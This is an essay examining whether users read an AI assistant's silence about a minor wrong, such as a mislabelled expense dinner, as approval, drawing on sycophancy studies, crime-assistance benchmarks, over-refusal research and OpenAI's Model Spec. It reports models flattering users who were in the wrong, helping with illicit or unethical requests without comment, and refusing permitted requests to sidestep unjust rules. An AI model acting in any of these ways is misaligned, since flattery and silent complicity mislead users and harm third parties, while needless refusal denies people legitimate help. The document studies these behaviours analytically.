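Suppose a manager tells a junior employee to enter the manager's own private dinner as a client meal. The junior notices the problem but is afraid of losing the job, and so enters the dinner as told without saying anything. This silence shows little about what the junior thinks, but the manager may still take it as agreement. In *Silence Misinterpreted*, Goldberg accepts that silence under oppression typically reflects many things other than acceptance. He argues that the presumption of acceptance helps explain what is wrong with silencing people, because others go on treating their silence as acceptance.

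An accountant who prepares the claim and knows about the friend meets all three conditions. Checking what belongs on a claim is part of the job, asking about an item takes a moment, and a client would expect the accountant to ask. The accountant's silence is good evidence that they see no problem, although they might be careless or dishonest.

It is harder to say whether the assistant's silence counts as approval. The employee typed "with a friend" into the chat, and current models can easily connect that with the label "client dinner". But the assistant may not know her firm's rules. If she had never mentioned the friend, it would have had nothing to notice, and she could not have inferred anything from its silence.

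An AI assistant could object by adding one sentence. It has no job to lose and doesn't get tired or shy, so most of Lackey's explanations for silence don't apply to it. One of them might apply to its developers, who could decide that it should object rarely so that users keep listening when it does. Users can't see that decision. The employee would attribute a colleague's silence to shyness or a bad day, but she may find no explanation for the assistant's silence except approval, even if the real one is a choice somebody made during training.

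Whether she would expect an objection depends largely on what she asked for. "Fix the total" is a request for arithmetic. If she had asked, "Does this all look right?", a reply that didn't mention the dinner would be close to a yes. Her expectations also depend on what she has seen the assistant object to before. A small wrong nearly falls under Goldberg's exception for trivial matters, so silence about a $62 dinner is weaker evidence of approval than silence about a forged invoice for $62,000.

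### How far silence should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes these comparisons more exact. Suppose the employee thinks there is a 0.5 probability that claiming the dinner is acceptable, in the sense that people at her firm would not mind. Assume that the silent party never objects to acceptable acts, and let *d* be the chance that it objects to an unacceptable one. After a silence, the probability that the claim is acceptable is

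0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *d*)), which simplifies to 1 ÷ (2 − *d*).

To object, the silent party has to notice the problem, be free to speak, and then speak, so *d* is the product of the chances of meeting these three conditions. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| Silent party | Notices | Free to object | Then objects | *d* | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 0% | – | – | 0% | 0.50 |
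| Frightened junior | 100% | 10% | 90% | 9% | 0.52 |
| Accountant | 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% | 0.84 |
| Assistant that objects to most wrongs | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Assistant that lets most minor wrongs pass | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% | 0.51 |

The two assistants give the same reply about the dinner, so the employee can't tell from it which one she is using. If she assumes that hers objects to 80% of unacceptable acts, its silence raises her belief that the act is acceptable to 0.83. But if it objects to only 5% of minor wrongs, the correct figure is 0.51. Out of 1,000 such requests, half of them unacceptable, it would object to 25 and stay silent on 975. She would expect about one in six of those 975 to be unacceptable, but nearly half would be.

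She could reasonably make this mistake. Suppose an assistant objects to 95% of grave wrongs and 5% of minor ones, and that five in every six wrongs she has seen or heard of it handling were grave. In her experience, it would have objected to 80% of wrongs overall. Her error would be to apply that overall rate to a minor wrong. An assistant's silence about minor wrongs can therefore mislead people if it objects only to grave ones, whereas the silence of an assistant that never objected to anything would not mislead anyone who knew that.

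The effect is smaller for someone who is already fairly sure of the answer. Suppose the employee is 95% sure that her firm would mind, and she thinks the assistant objects to 80% of unacceptable claims. Its silence then raises her belief that the claim is acceptable from 5% to 21%. This is a large change, but she would still think the claim was probably unacceptable.

A second silence about the same kind of dinner adds very little evidence if the assistant was trained not to comment on such dinners, because it was almost certain after the first. If she treated the two silences as independent evidence, her probability would rise too far, from 0.5 to 0.96. Silence is also uninformative when an assistant objects indiscriminately. If it attached a warning to 80% of honest and dishonest claims alike, a claim without a warning would be no more likely to be honest than any other.

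### Warning labels on some headlines

Fact-checkers face a version of this problem because they can't check every news story. When they put warnings on some false stories, readers may think that a story without a warning has passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, predicted this with a Bayesian model and tested it in two experiments.

In the first, 5,271 Americans judged 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw no warnings, while others saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants who saw no warnings rated the false headlines 0.220 for accuracy. When half had warnings, participants rated the false headlines with warnings 0.187 and those without 0.229. The rise from 0.220 to 0.229 was tiny but statistically significant, and about a third as large as the fall that the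 warnings produced.

The second experiment used a more noticeable label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red, and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. With no labels, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped, people would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. Of the people who saw stamps, 38% said they thought headlines without one had been checked and verified.

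These people were reasoning fairly well. The experimenters had told them that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. Of the unstamped headlines, 16 were true and 4 were false, so an unstamped headline had a 0.8 chance of being true, as the formula gives for *d* = 0.75. Their inference was sound on average, but it also made the unstamped false headlines more believable. The employee is worse off, because nobody has told her what share of small wrongs her assistant lets through.

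Stamping a false headline reduced sharing of it by 13.7 percentage points, while sharing of unstamped false headlines rose by 6.4 points. If those effects stayed the same size, fact-checkers would have to stamp at least 32% of false headlines to reduce their sharing overall. Pennycook and colleagues point out that fact-checkers usually label only blatant falsehoods, which may make slanted but not wholly invented stories seem more accurate. The worry about an assistant that objects to fraud but says nothing about a mislabelled dinner is very similar.

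When the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, the effect disappeared. People would then have shared only 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, below the original 29.8%. The extra stamps made it clear that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines. An assistant could do something similar by telling the employee, "I've checked the arithmetic, but not whether each item is allowed."

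The effect may not be reliable. In another experiment, "Disputed" and "Rated false" labels made no difference to how accurate people thought headlines without labels were. The inference is also easier to draw with headlines, because readers see many together, some with warnings and some without, whereas someone using an assistant for expenses might go months without seeing it object to anything.

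### From approval to frequency

The calculation was about whether the dinner is acceptable, which is a matter of injunctive norms. An objection expresses disapproval, so the lack of one is evidence about approval, but it isn't direct evidence about how many people do the same thing. For example, if an assistant translates an expense report into Latin without objecting, that doesn't suggest that Latin expense reports are common.

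Even to infer an injunctive norm from the assistant's reaction, she has to treat that reaction as a sign of what people at her firm would think, because such a norm belongs to a group and the assistant is not a member of the firm. Jackson and Williams's concern that robots can weaken norms relies on a similar inference.

To infer a descriptive norm, that padding is common, she needs a further assumption. She might think that the assistant treats padding as an everyday request because it gets many of them, or that people usually tolerate what is common. Suppose she believes that assistants object to 30% of unusual wrongs but only 10% of common ones, and starts with a 0.5 probability that padding is common. The chance of silence is then 90% if padding is common and 70% if it is unusual, so her probability that it is common should rise to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56. If she thinks that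 an assistant's objections don't depend on how common a wrong is, her probability should stay at 0.5.

People may not separate the two kinds of norm so carefully. In Koudenburg's work, people who heard a conversation flow on after a sexist remark concluded that the others agreed and that the opinion was common. If users respond to assistants in the same way, silence could affect both perceived norms. An assistant's objection can also show how common a behavior is, sometimes more directly than silence does. If the assistant says "This is a very common mistake on expense claims," it is objecting, but the employee also learns that many other people have claimed for the same sort of dinner.

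## Whether people take a machine's lack of objection as approval

The employee infers an attitude from the assistant's silence, then treats that attitude as a guide to what people at her firm do or accept. These steps are the second and third premises, and either could fail when the silent party is a machine. She might think that software has no attitude to dinners, or that it has one her colleagues don't share.

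### Computers as social actors

According to the established "Computers As Social Actors" hypothesis, people apply to computers the social habits they learned with one another. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams extend this hypothesis to morality. They suppose that people see a talking robot as a member of the community who can keep norms, break them and be blamed. Their worry that robots can weaken norms depends on this assumption.

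Experiments on cheating give patchy support to the idea that people take a machine's lack of objection as approval. A robot in the room has sometimes reduced cheating about as much as a person did. But *If you Cheat, I Cheat* (2021) describes a field study in which people walked past food labelled "reserved" while a human, a robot or nobody watched over it. They behaved more dishonestly in front of the robot than in front of the human. It also describes work in which people who played a game near a robot cheated as often as people who played alone. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that people are more often dishonest with a machine than with a human, whether or not the machine has human-like features. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, honesty fell when people had machines report their die rolls for them.

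In the game, people did not cheat more in front of a robot that watched and did nothing than they did alone, as they should have if they took its silence as approval. However, nobody had any reason to expect those robots to object, so under the conditions for informative silence, people could infer little from their silence. An assistant that answers a message about the dinner differs because it has responded to what the employee told it.

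### A robot that asked which computer to knock over

Jackson and Williams studied how a robot responds to a request. Robots that can ask for clarification typically do so as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before the software has checked whether the command is acceptable. If someone orders such a robot to punch Sean, it asks which Sean. Even if it is programmed never to punch anyone, its question has already given the impression that it is willing.

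In 2019 they tested how this impression affects people. Sixty Americans recruited online first read a reminder that robots should behave ethically. They then watched a short video in which a person asked Pepper, a humanoid robot, whether a colleague's experiment was still running, and the robot gestured to the computer that had been running it all night. Afterwards, participants rated how morally acceptable it would be for the robot to knock a computer over, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible), and how acceptable the robot would believe it to be. Participants were clearly against it at this stage, and their own ratings averaged between 1.8 and 2.6.

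Half of them then saw the person say "Please knock over the computer" and the robot ask whether it should knock over the left one or the right one. The other half, the control group, saw the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over". Everyone answered the two questions again afterwards. Two people failed to recognise the robot in a final attention check, which left 58 for the analysis, 29 in each group.

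Compared with the control group, people who saw the "knock over" exchange moved towards thinking the act permissible by 1.03 standard deviations, with a 95% probability that the true figure lay between about 0.5 and 1.6. If the changes followed a bell curve, a random member of the "knock over" group would have moved further in that direction than a random member of the control group about 77% of the time. The data were about 310 times as likely if the groups differed as if they did not (a Bayes factor of 309.6). Ratings of what the robot believed shifted by almost the same amount.

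A Bayes factor of 310 is strong evidence that something changed people's ratings, but it doesn't show what, because the two groups heard different commands as well as different questions. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's request may have caused the shift. It easily could have, since someone who works in a laboratory presumably knows which computers matter. They also acknowledge that people may have grown used to the idea of knocking over a computer, which the control group encountered only in the questionnaires.

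The researchers also didn't find out what participants inferred. People may have decided that damaging important equipment was acceptable, that these two computers weren't important after all, or that whoever built the robot had a good reason to let it knock things over. Only the first inference would be a weaker norm.

The wording of the questions limits what the result can show about the third premise. Participants said what was permissible for *the robot*, which might differ from what they would allow themselves. They also gave their own moral judgement and did not estimate anyone else's. The researchers collected only ratings, so the experiment did not test whether participants would knock over a computer themselves. Participants gave those ratings within minutes, having just read about the importance of ethics, a reminder that an employee sorting receipts does not get.

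The robot also asked a question instead of staying silent, and the question only makes sense if the robot is willing to knock over one of the computers. A robot that would refuse either way has no need to know which. The closest equivalent on the expense claim would be an assistant asking, "Should Tuesday's dinner go under client meals or client entertainment?" It is hard to say whether this sounds more like approval than silent help does. The question shows that the assistant has considered the dinner in particular, but the assistant could still refuse later, whereas with silent help the report is already finished.

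In an earlier text version, Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, asked 60 people to imagine telling a robot to destroy a computer, or to inspect one, and getting the same kind of question back. The Bayes factor for the participants' own judgement was about 107. These participants imagined giving the command themselves, while those in the video version watched someone else give it, but the effects were similar. This weakly suggests that an exchange with a machine can influence onlookers as well as the person who takes part in it.

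### The same request with two different replies

In a later experiment, Jackson and Williams removed both rival explanations by keeping the human's request the same for everyone. Eighty participants watched a person arrive at an empty office, decide they deserved a bonus for working alone, and ask the robot Pepper to steal the cash box. Pepper asked one group's person whether to steal the green box or the red one, and told the other's that it could not steal either because stealing was forbidden. Participants rated the theft only once, afterwards, so they had no earlier questionnaire to get used to.

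Those who heard the question rated the theft as more permissible than those who heard the refusal. The Bayes factor for this difference was 18.7, enough to take someone from even odds to 95% confidence. For the difference in what participants thought the robot believed, it was about 12,900. People clearly infer a machine's attitude from its reply, which supports part of the second premise. The evidence that their own judgement follows that attitude is weaker but still fairly good.

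It remains unclear which reply had the effect. The robot's refusal contained the word "forbidden" twice, so it may have strengthened the norm against stealing while the question had no effect. Jackson and Williams allow for this when they write that their new system reinforced the norm "or at least avoided weakening" it. To find out, they would have needed a group that saw the request and no reply. A group that saw the robot fetch the box without speaking would have been an even closer test of silent help. The video of the question also stopped before the robot could refuse, which it would have done once it knew which box the person meant.

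### Assistants that take the user's side

Pepper's lines came from a script or a rule-based system. For the assistants people now use, the best evidence concerns social sycophancy, an AI system's excessive affirmation of a user's actions or self-image. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and five colleagues measured how common it is and how it affects people.

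Researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that each of these posters was in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Some of the disputes were about very minor wrongdoing. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. A human reply pointed out that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home from parks without bins. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

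Part of the 51% comes from the choice of posts. The researchers used only cases in which the community blamed the poster, so the human rate of affirmation was 0% by construction and every disagreement counted against the models. A second panel of people would also have disagreed with the first occasionally. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings held up when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead. In July 2026 they replied in *Science* to questions about the method from a critic named Meng, conceding that "any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison point" (quoted in the blog Simanaitis Says, 2026). One reason they give is that users treat the same system as an adviser, a source of neutral opinion, an editor and an assistant. The employee with her receipts mostly wants an editor, and people forgive an editor for not mentioning things that an adviser should.

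The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements in which people described something potentially harmful that they had done or might do, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the action 47% of the time. Few of the statements resemble a padded expense claim. The preprint lists 144 under workplace misconduct and 65 under academic matters and cheating, together about 3% of the total, and its example of the second category is a student wondering whether to "wing" a maths placement test. The tests all ran between March and August 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

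### Replies that take no stand

The 47% covers only replies that took an explicit position. To get it, the researchers had GPT-4o sort each reply into one of four classes: it rejected the user's action, explicitly endorsed it, implicitly endorsed it, or was neutral or irrelevant. Their example of implicit endorsement is a reply that answers the user's question without addressing the action, which is very nearly the definition of silent help. They then set aside the implicit and neutral replies and calculated

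explicit endorsements ÷ (explicit endorsements + explicit rejections).

This removes most of the data. The median model took an explicit position in 1,432 of its 6,560 replies to the harmful statements, or 22%. If 47% of those were endorsements, about a tenth of all replies openly endorsed the action, slightly more than a tenth rejected it, and nearly eight in ten did neither. Some of the replies that did neither presumably helped without commenting on the action, and others answered statements that called for no comment. The Reddit figure has a different limitation, because the researchers made the models choose between two verdicts, which left them no way to stay silent. When the researchers let the models answer freely and counted explicit positions, the rate of endorsement was 56%.

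They had good reason to set the unclear replies aside, because people could not sort them reliably. Two trained students labelled a sample of replies and agreed 84% of the time when choosing between endorsement and rejection. With all four classes, they agreed only 49% of the time, and they mostly disagreed about whether a reply was implicitly endorsing or merely neutral. If two people trained for the task often disagree about whether a reply approves of something, the employee and a colleague might well read the same tidied report differently. The second premise may therefore be true of only some users.

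Cheng and colleagues suspect that a model affirms users when it doesn't object. If someone writes "I think X. What should I do?" and the model offers suggestions without pushback, they argue, the user can take the reply as agreement with X. When they counted these implicit endorsements along with the explicit ones, their main result held, and almost every model still endorsed users more often than people did.

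Even open affirmation can sound neutral. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the models rarely told users they were "right". When one user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, the model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. A user who is used to this kind of approval might have trouble telling it apart from no opinion.

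### What affirmation does to people

The evidence on how users are affected comes from three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

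After the live chats, people whose model had taken their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than people whose model had not. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to take those steps. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies as better and trusted the model behind them more.

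All of these figures compare approval with disapproval. In the live chats, the 1.04 points amounted to a 25% increase, so the average rating must have been about 4.2 after criticism and 5.2 after affirmation. A silent reply might have produced a rating of 5.2, which would make silence as harmful as flattery, or 4.2, which would make it no more harmful than an objection. Cheng and colleagues list the missing neutral group as a limitation and add that, in practice, neutral responses were "often interpreted as implicitly affirming".

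This brief observation is the most direct evidence from present-day assistants for the second premise. But it comes from people discussing personal conflicts, who were usually hoping to hear whether they had behaved badly, so they would readily notice a reply that didn't tell them. Someone who asked for a correct total and got one has less reason to notice that anything is missing.

One of the experiments also tested whether it matters that the words come from a machine. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, although AI had written all of them. People trusted the supposed AI less and thought its replies were worse, but affirmation influenced them just as much. I doubt that this applies to silence. "You did nothing wrong" means the same thing even to a reader who distrusts its source. People can interpret silence only through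 what they expect of the silent party, so the employee's beliefs about the machine could matter a great deal.

One such belief is that assistants are impartial. Participants who saw the source of a reply as more objective were more strongly affected by affirmation, and Stanford University notes that people rated the affirming and critical models as equally objective. An employee who thinks her assistant is an impartial checker would presumably also read more into its silence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) suggests that correcting that belief might not be enough. But those labels concerned flattery, and a note that the assistant had checked only the arithmetic might work better.

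### From the machine's view to other people's

The third premise requires people to come to think that most others would agree with them, which is different from becoming surer that they were right. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) explain why a machine might be a poor guide to social norms and why it might be an unusually good one. Norms arise from how humans behave, so advice from a human should be more informative about them. But a language model has learned from text by a vast number of people, and someone who knows this might treat its advice as a summary of what most people think and give it more weight than one colleague's opinion. Or the source might hardly matter, because people who are tempted to cheat want an excuse, and a machine can supply one as well as a person can.

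To find out, they first paid 367 people to write advice for someone about to roll a die in private and report the result for money. Some writers earned a bonus if the reader reported honestly, and others if the reader reported a six, the best-paid number. The researchers trained GPT-J, a small language model by today's standards, on these texts so that it would write both kinds of advice. Then 1,817 other people each rolled a die and reported the result for between £0.50 and £3. Eight groups first read advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty, written by either a human or GPT-J, and either were told which had written it or were not. A ninth group read no advice.

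Dishonest advice made people more dishonest, equally so whether a human or GPT-J had written it. Telling people the source made no difference. Honest advice from either source had no effect. One would expect this pattern if the advice served as an excuse, but it could also arise if both arguments about norms are correct and roughly cancel out. If excuses explain it, the third premise may be unnecessary. The employee could tell herself that the assistant saw the dinner and processed it anyway, and feel better about claiming it without changing her mind about her colleagues, although silence is a weaker excuse than a paragraph that recommends lying.

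The group that received no advice is the nearest thing to silence in any of these experiments. It was about as honest as the groups that read general encouragement to be honest, so saying nothing did no measurable harm by comparison. But receiving no advice is only loosely comparable to an adviser knowing about a lie and letting it pass, because these participants had told nobody what they meant to report.

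In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants considered whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and ChatGPT's advice swayed them even when it gave no reason. This makes it more plausible that a bare sign of approval could have some influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), however, a control chatbot produced no change in moral judgements, while a chatbot instructed to nudge people's ratings of immoral acts during a five-minute talk shifted them towards strictness or leniency. Perhaps talking to a machine doesn't change people's standards unless it pushes them, though the study had only 53 participants and could easily have missed a slight effect.

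### An experiment on silence itself

No known experiment directly compares silent help, a remark and a refusal. One difficulty is that researchers cannot ethically require participants to ask a robot for something they believe to be immoral, which is partly why Jackson and Williams used videos. Researchers could avoid this by having participants handle another person's request. For example, each participant might work as a temporary bookkeeper for half an hour and give an assistant an invented traveller's receipts and the traveller's note that Tuesday's client dinner was really with a friend.

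Everyone would send the same material and be randomly assigned to one of four groups. The first would get a report with no comment on the dinner. The second would get the same report plus one sentence about the label. The third would get a report that left out the dinner and explained why. The fourth would know that its assistant had received the amounts but not the note, so the assistant's silence could not be a reaction to the friend. If people who got a remark were more honest than people who got silence, only a comparison with the fourth group could show whether the remark had made people more honest or the silence had made them less so.

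The researchers would then ask participants whether the assistant seemed to find the label acceptable, which tests the second premise. To test the third, participants would guess how many of the others would claim such a dinner and how many would object to it, with a small bonus for accuracy. Finally, as a test of conduct, each would report a private die roll for money, without the assistant. If people who got silent help thought the assistant approved, but guessed the same about other people as the fourth group did, the argument would fail at the third premise. Any extra cheating on the die roll would then need another explanation, such as the excuse.

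It would also be worth having half the participants ask the assistant to fix the total and half ask whether everything looked right, since the second group should be more likely to take silence as approval.

The main expense would be recruiting enough people. If 30% of the fourth group lied about the die and silent help raised this to 40%, the researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take nearly 1,400 per group. The smaller rise is more realistic to plan for, because in Isler and Gächter's experiment even people who saw exactly how much a peer had cheated changed their own behaviour only slightly.

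## What assistants say, and are told to say, about users' small wrongs

The argument about silence starts from the premise that assistants often help with minor wrongdoing without commenting on it. Checking this requires recording both whether the assistant helped and whether it commented on the wrongdoing in the same reply. A test that counts only refusals doesn't distinguish a warning followed by help from help without comment. The research on social sycophancy has a different gap, because its main figures leave out replies that took no position.

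### Help and warnings in criminal cases

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, made both measurements on requests for help with crimes. With a language model's help, they turned court judgments from China and the United States into first-person accounts, one of them about smuggling rice, and added a question that revealed what the person wanted. The resulting benchmark, EVIL ("evaluation using illicit instructions"), has 5,747 such messages covering 269 types of offence. Some ask for help with the act itself, and others ask for an excuse afterwards.

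The researchers sent the messages to ten widely used models. Another language model scored the replies using specific rules, such as whether a reply contained any assistance or advice, and people checked that this scoring was reliable. Each reply received separate scores for withholding help, giving a warning or responsible guidance, and correctly identifying the legal problem. The table shows the results for six of the models on the American cases. The last column is calculated from the first two.

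| Model | Withheld help | Warned or guided | Named the legal problem | Helped with no warning or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 24% | 15% | 19–43% |
| o3-mini | 71% | 4% | 4% | 24–29% |
| Llama-3.1 | 85% | 1% | 3% | 14–15% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 67% | 60% | 52% | 0–33% |
| Mistral-3.1 | 46% | 53% | 31% | 1–47% |
| Magistral | 25% | 17% | 18% | 58–75% |

GPT-4o, for example, helped in 43% of cases and gave a warning or guidance in 24%. Between 19% and 43% of its replies therefore helped without any warning or guidance, depending on how many of the warnings came with help and how many with refusals.

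o3-mini refused much more often than GPT-4o, but it may also have given silent help more often, because it hardly ever warned users when it did help. Llama-3.1 withheld help most often, mainly through brief replies such as "I cannot help with that", which don't explain what is wrong with the task.

Mistral-3.1 warned users more often than it withheld help, so at least 7% of its replies must have warned the user and still helped. In the Chinese cases, the same calculation gives at least 25%. Models therefore already comment on a wrong while helping with it, at least when the wrong is a crime.

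The last column only approximates silent help. Llama-3.1 named the legal problem slightly more often than it gave a warning, so a reply could identify the offence without counting as a warning. A few of the replies in the column may therefore have mentioned the offence.

### More help with lesser offences

The same models were more careful about violence. GPT-4o withheld help from violent requests more often than from non-violent ones, by 3.5 to 12 percentage points on the American cases and 8 to 18 points on the Chinese cases. In both countries, the models on average withheld help in fewer than 60% of cases involving smuggling, disorderly conduct or illegal gambling. The rate was below half when people wanted to harbour an offender.

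The Chinese judgments also record the length of each offender's sentence. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 withheld help more often for crimes that had brought longer sentences. Since most real offences bring short sentences, Wang and colleagues conclude that the models gave the most help with the most common crimes.

Every case in the benchmark came from a criminal court, so the data don't show whether this trend extends to a $62 dinner, where it would predict even more help. Two other results point in opposite directions for a padded claim. The models withheld help more often for offences against property than for offences against society in general, and padding takes money from a particular firm. But they were more willing to give people a misleading justification for something they had already done than to help them do it. For o3-mini on the American cases, this gap was between 14 and 21 points.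 Calling Tuesday's dinner a client meal is a small justification of that sort, because the dinner is over and only the account of it is false.

How often the models withheld help also varied with the user's identity, when the messages mentioned it. In the American cases, GPT-4o and o3-mini withheld help from non-White users slightly less often than from White users, by about 2 to 7 points. In the Chinese cases, GPT-4o withheld help from elderly users less often than from young adults, by 4 to 7 points. These comparisons didn't cover warnings, but if warnings varied in the same way, two colleagues with identical receipts could come away with different impressions of what is acceptable.

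All of these percentages describe old models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and has introduced several newer models since. The requests also differ greatly from the employee's. Each EVIL message contains a question that reveals an illegal purpose, whereas she mentions a friend in passing while asking for help with a total.

### Tests closer to everyday work

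More recent research has tested requests to break professional rules, most of which would not lead to criminal prosecution. *TenetBench* (2026) tested fourteen combinations of language model and reasoning mode on requests in Russian to breach professional codes of ethics, each tied to a particular clause. Eleven of the combinations produced content that conflicted with the clause on most of these requests, usually "without comment".

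This is the best available support for the first premise. If "most" and "mostly" each mean more than half, those eleven combinations together gave silent help with over a quarter of the requests, and the real share could be much higher.

The models could usually tell that something was wrong. They largely agreed about which requests were recognisably improper but differed in how many of those they declined. So a model's silence about a breach often isn't due to a failure to notice it, and noticing is one of the conditions for silence to be informative. A model's product line and generation mattered more than its size, which suggests that the differences come more from how developers train their models than from how capable the models are.

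*TenetBench* also counted replies that completed the task in a way that respected the code. For the expense report, such a reply would move Tuesday's dinner to personal spending and finish the rest. The share of these replies barely differed between models, so the higher-ranked models did better by declining more often.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) found a similar gap between recognising a wrong and acting on it. Models could identify requests that violated research integrity when explicitly asked to, but they did not always refuse them. The way a request was presented could change the response.

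One explanation is that a direct question makes the wrong the topic of the conversation, while an ordinary request leaves it in the background. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) offers an account of why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs, based on how people use language in context. Accommodation means accepting a speaker's assumptions without checking them, and its opposite, epistemic vigilance, means checking what someone says before accepting it. People need both to get through a conversation without believing everything they hear.

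If this explanation is right for expense claims, small changes in the employee's wording should affect whether the assistant objects. "Can I claim Tuesday's dinner as a client meal?" is a question about the label, so an assistant that knows the rule can answer no, whereas "Put Tuesday with the other client meals" takes the label for granted. Many test requests miss this difference because they state the wrong outright. *Lumen-bench* (2026), for example, includes a user who asks for ten invented citations that "look real but don't exist". The model can't do that task without committing the wrong, so tests like this may underestimate how often assistants say nothing when the wrong is incidental.

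The misconduct research also found a partial remedy. Models refused more misconduct requests when their system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything, encouraged them to consider the norms of responsible research first. An employer could try the same thing by putting its expense policy in the system prompt, which would also give the assistant rules it may not otherwise know. However, the prompt increased refusals, and a firm might prefer an assistant that mentions the label and lets the employee correct it.

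Some evidence suggests that assistants object too much. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without legitimate authority. Across seven model families, models declined to help in 75% of responses. They did so even when the request had no potential for harmful use, and even when they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience.

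This looks hard to reconcile with *TenetBench*, where most models went along with most breaches. The different models and languages may explain some of the discrepancy. Models may also react more to the wording of a request than to the wrong it involves. Someone who asks how to evade an absurd rule is open about meaning to break it, unlike someone who asks for a tidy report. Nobody seems to have tested this by presenting the same breach to a model both as an openly stated aim and as a detail in a routine task.

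If this is true, the combination is worse than either fault alone. An assistant that had once refused to help the employee get around a silly parking rule would seem strict to her, so its silence about the dinner would mislead her more.

### OpenAI's rules, applied to the dinner

Developers also influence what assistants say by writing rules for their behavior. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) sets rules for the company's models and gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule in conversation. Users can explicitly override a "user" rule, and the context of a conversation can be enough to override a "guideline". OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently in August 2026 according to its release notes, which mention clarifying how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

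Under one root rule, the assistant should refuse to help a user who indicates an illicit intent, even if it would give someone else the same information, because helping would be "an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior". In one example, a user who wants to build a spherical bomb asks for its volume. The assistant must not answer. It also must not decline to help with the bomb and then supply the formula for the volume of a sphere, which OpenAI labels as denying the intent but helping anyway.

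The reason given for this rule is close to the second premise, since it assumes that an assistant's actions can convey approval. OpenAI similarly says of political topics that refusing to discuss a polarising event "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". The company, which develops one of the most popular assistants, offers no evidence that users draw either inference, but it evidently finds the idea plausible enough to build rules on it.

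When the intent is unclear, the assistant should assume the best and usually comply. It should never ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If it mentions that something is illegal, it should not judge or shame the user. Another root rule forbids it to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", so it could not report the dinner to the accounts department. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives part of the reasoning, which is that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

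The employee's first message is unclear in this way. Her comment about the friend might be an excuse for claiming the dinner, or a correction she expects the assistant to make. She might also honestly believe her firm pays for any dinner on a trip.

Assuming good faith is a reason for the assistant to speak up here. OpenAI tells the assistant to presume that users have a weak preference for truth and for human flourishing in general. An honest employee would want to know that her report contains a false label. An assistant that stays silent out of politeness treats her as dishonest, since only a dishonest employee would prefer silence.

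Two further rules support making a remark. The first compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who normally just does the task but will "briefly and respectfully" point out a conflict with the user's long-term goals, then accept the user's decision. The second covers requests to transform a text, such as by reformatting it. The assistant shouldn't make changes the user didn't ask for, but in a live chat it may tell the user that changes are needed. In OpenAI's example, someone asks for type labels in code that contains a bug, and the assistant adds the labels, leaves the bug alone and mentions it. Similarly, an assistant working on an expense report could leave the dinner's label alone and mention it.

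But the conscientious-employee rule is only a guideline, so the context can override it. An assistant might decide that "fix the total" rules out comments on the dinner. The rule is also about the user's goals, and her employer is the one losing money. An assistant could follow it by pointing out that she might lose her job over a false claim, without mentioning the firm's $62.

A rule about honesty gives more weight to the employer's interests. By default, the assistant should not mislead third parties by lying or by deliberately withholding information that matters. The accounts department is a third party, and the label would mislead it. But this is a user-level rule, so an explicit instruction can override it.

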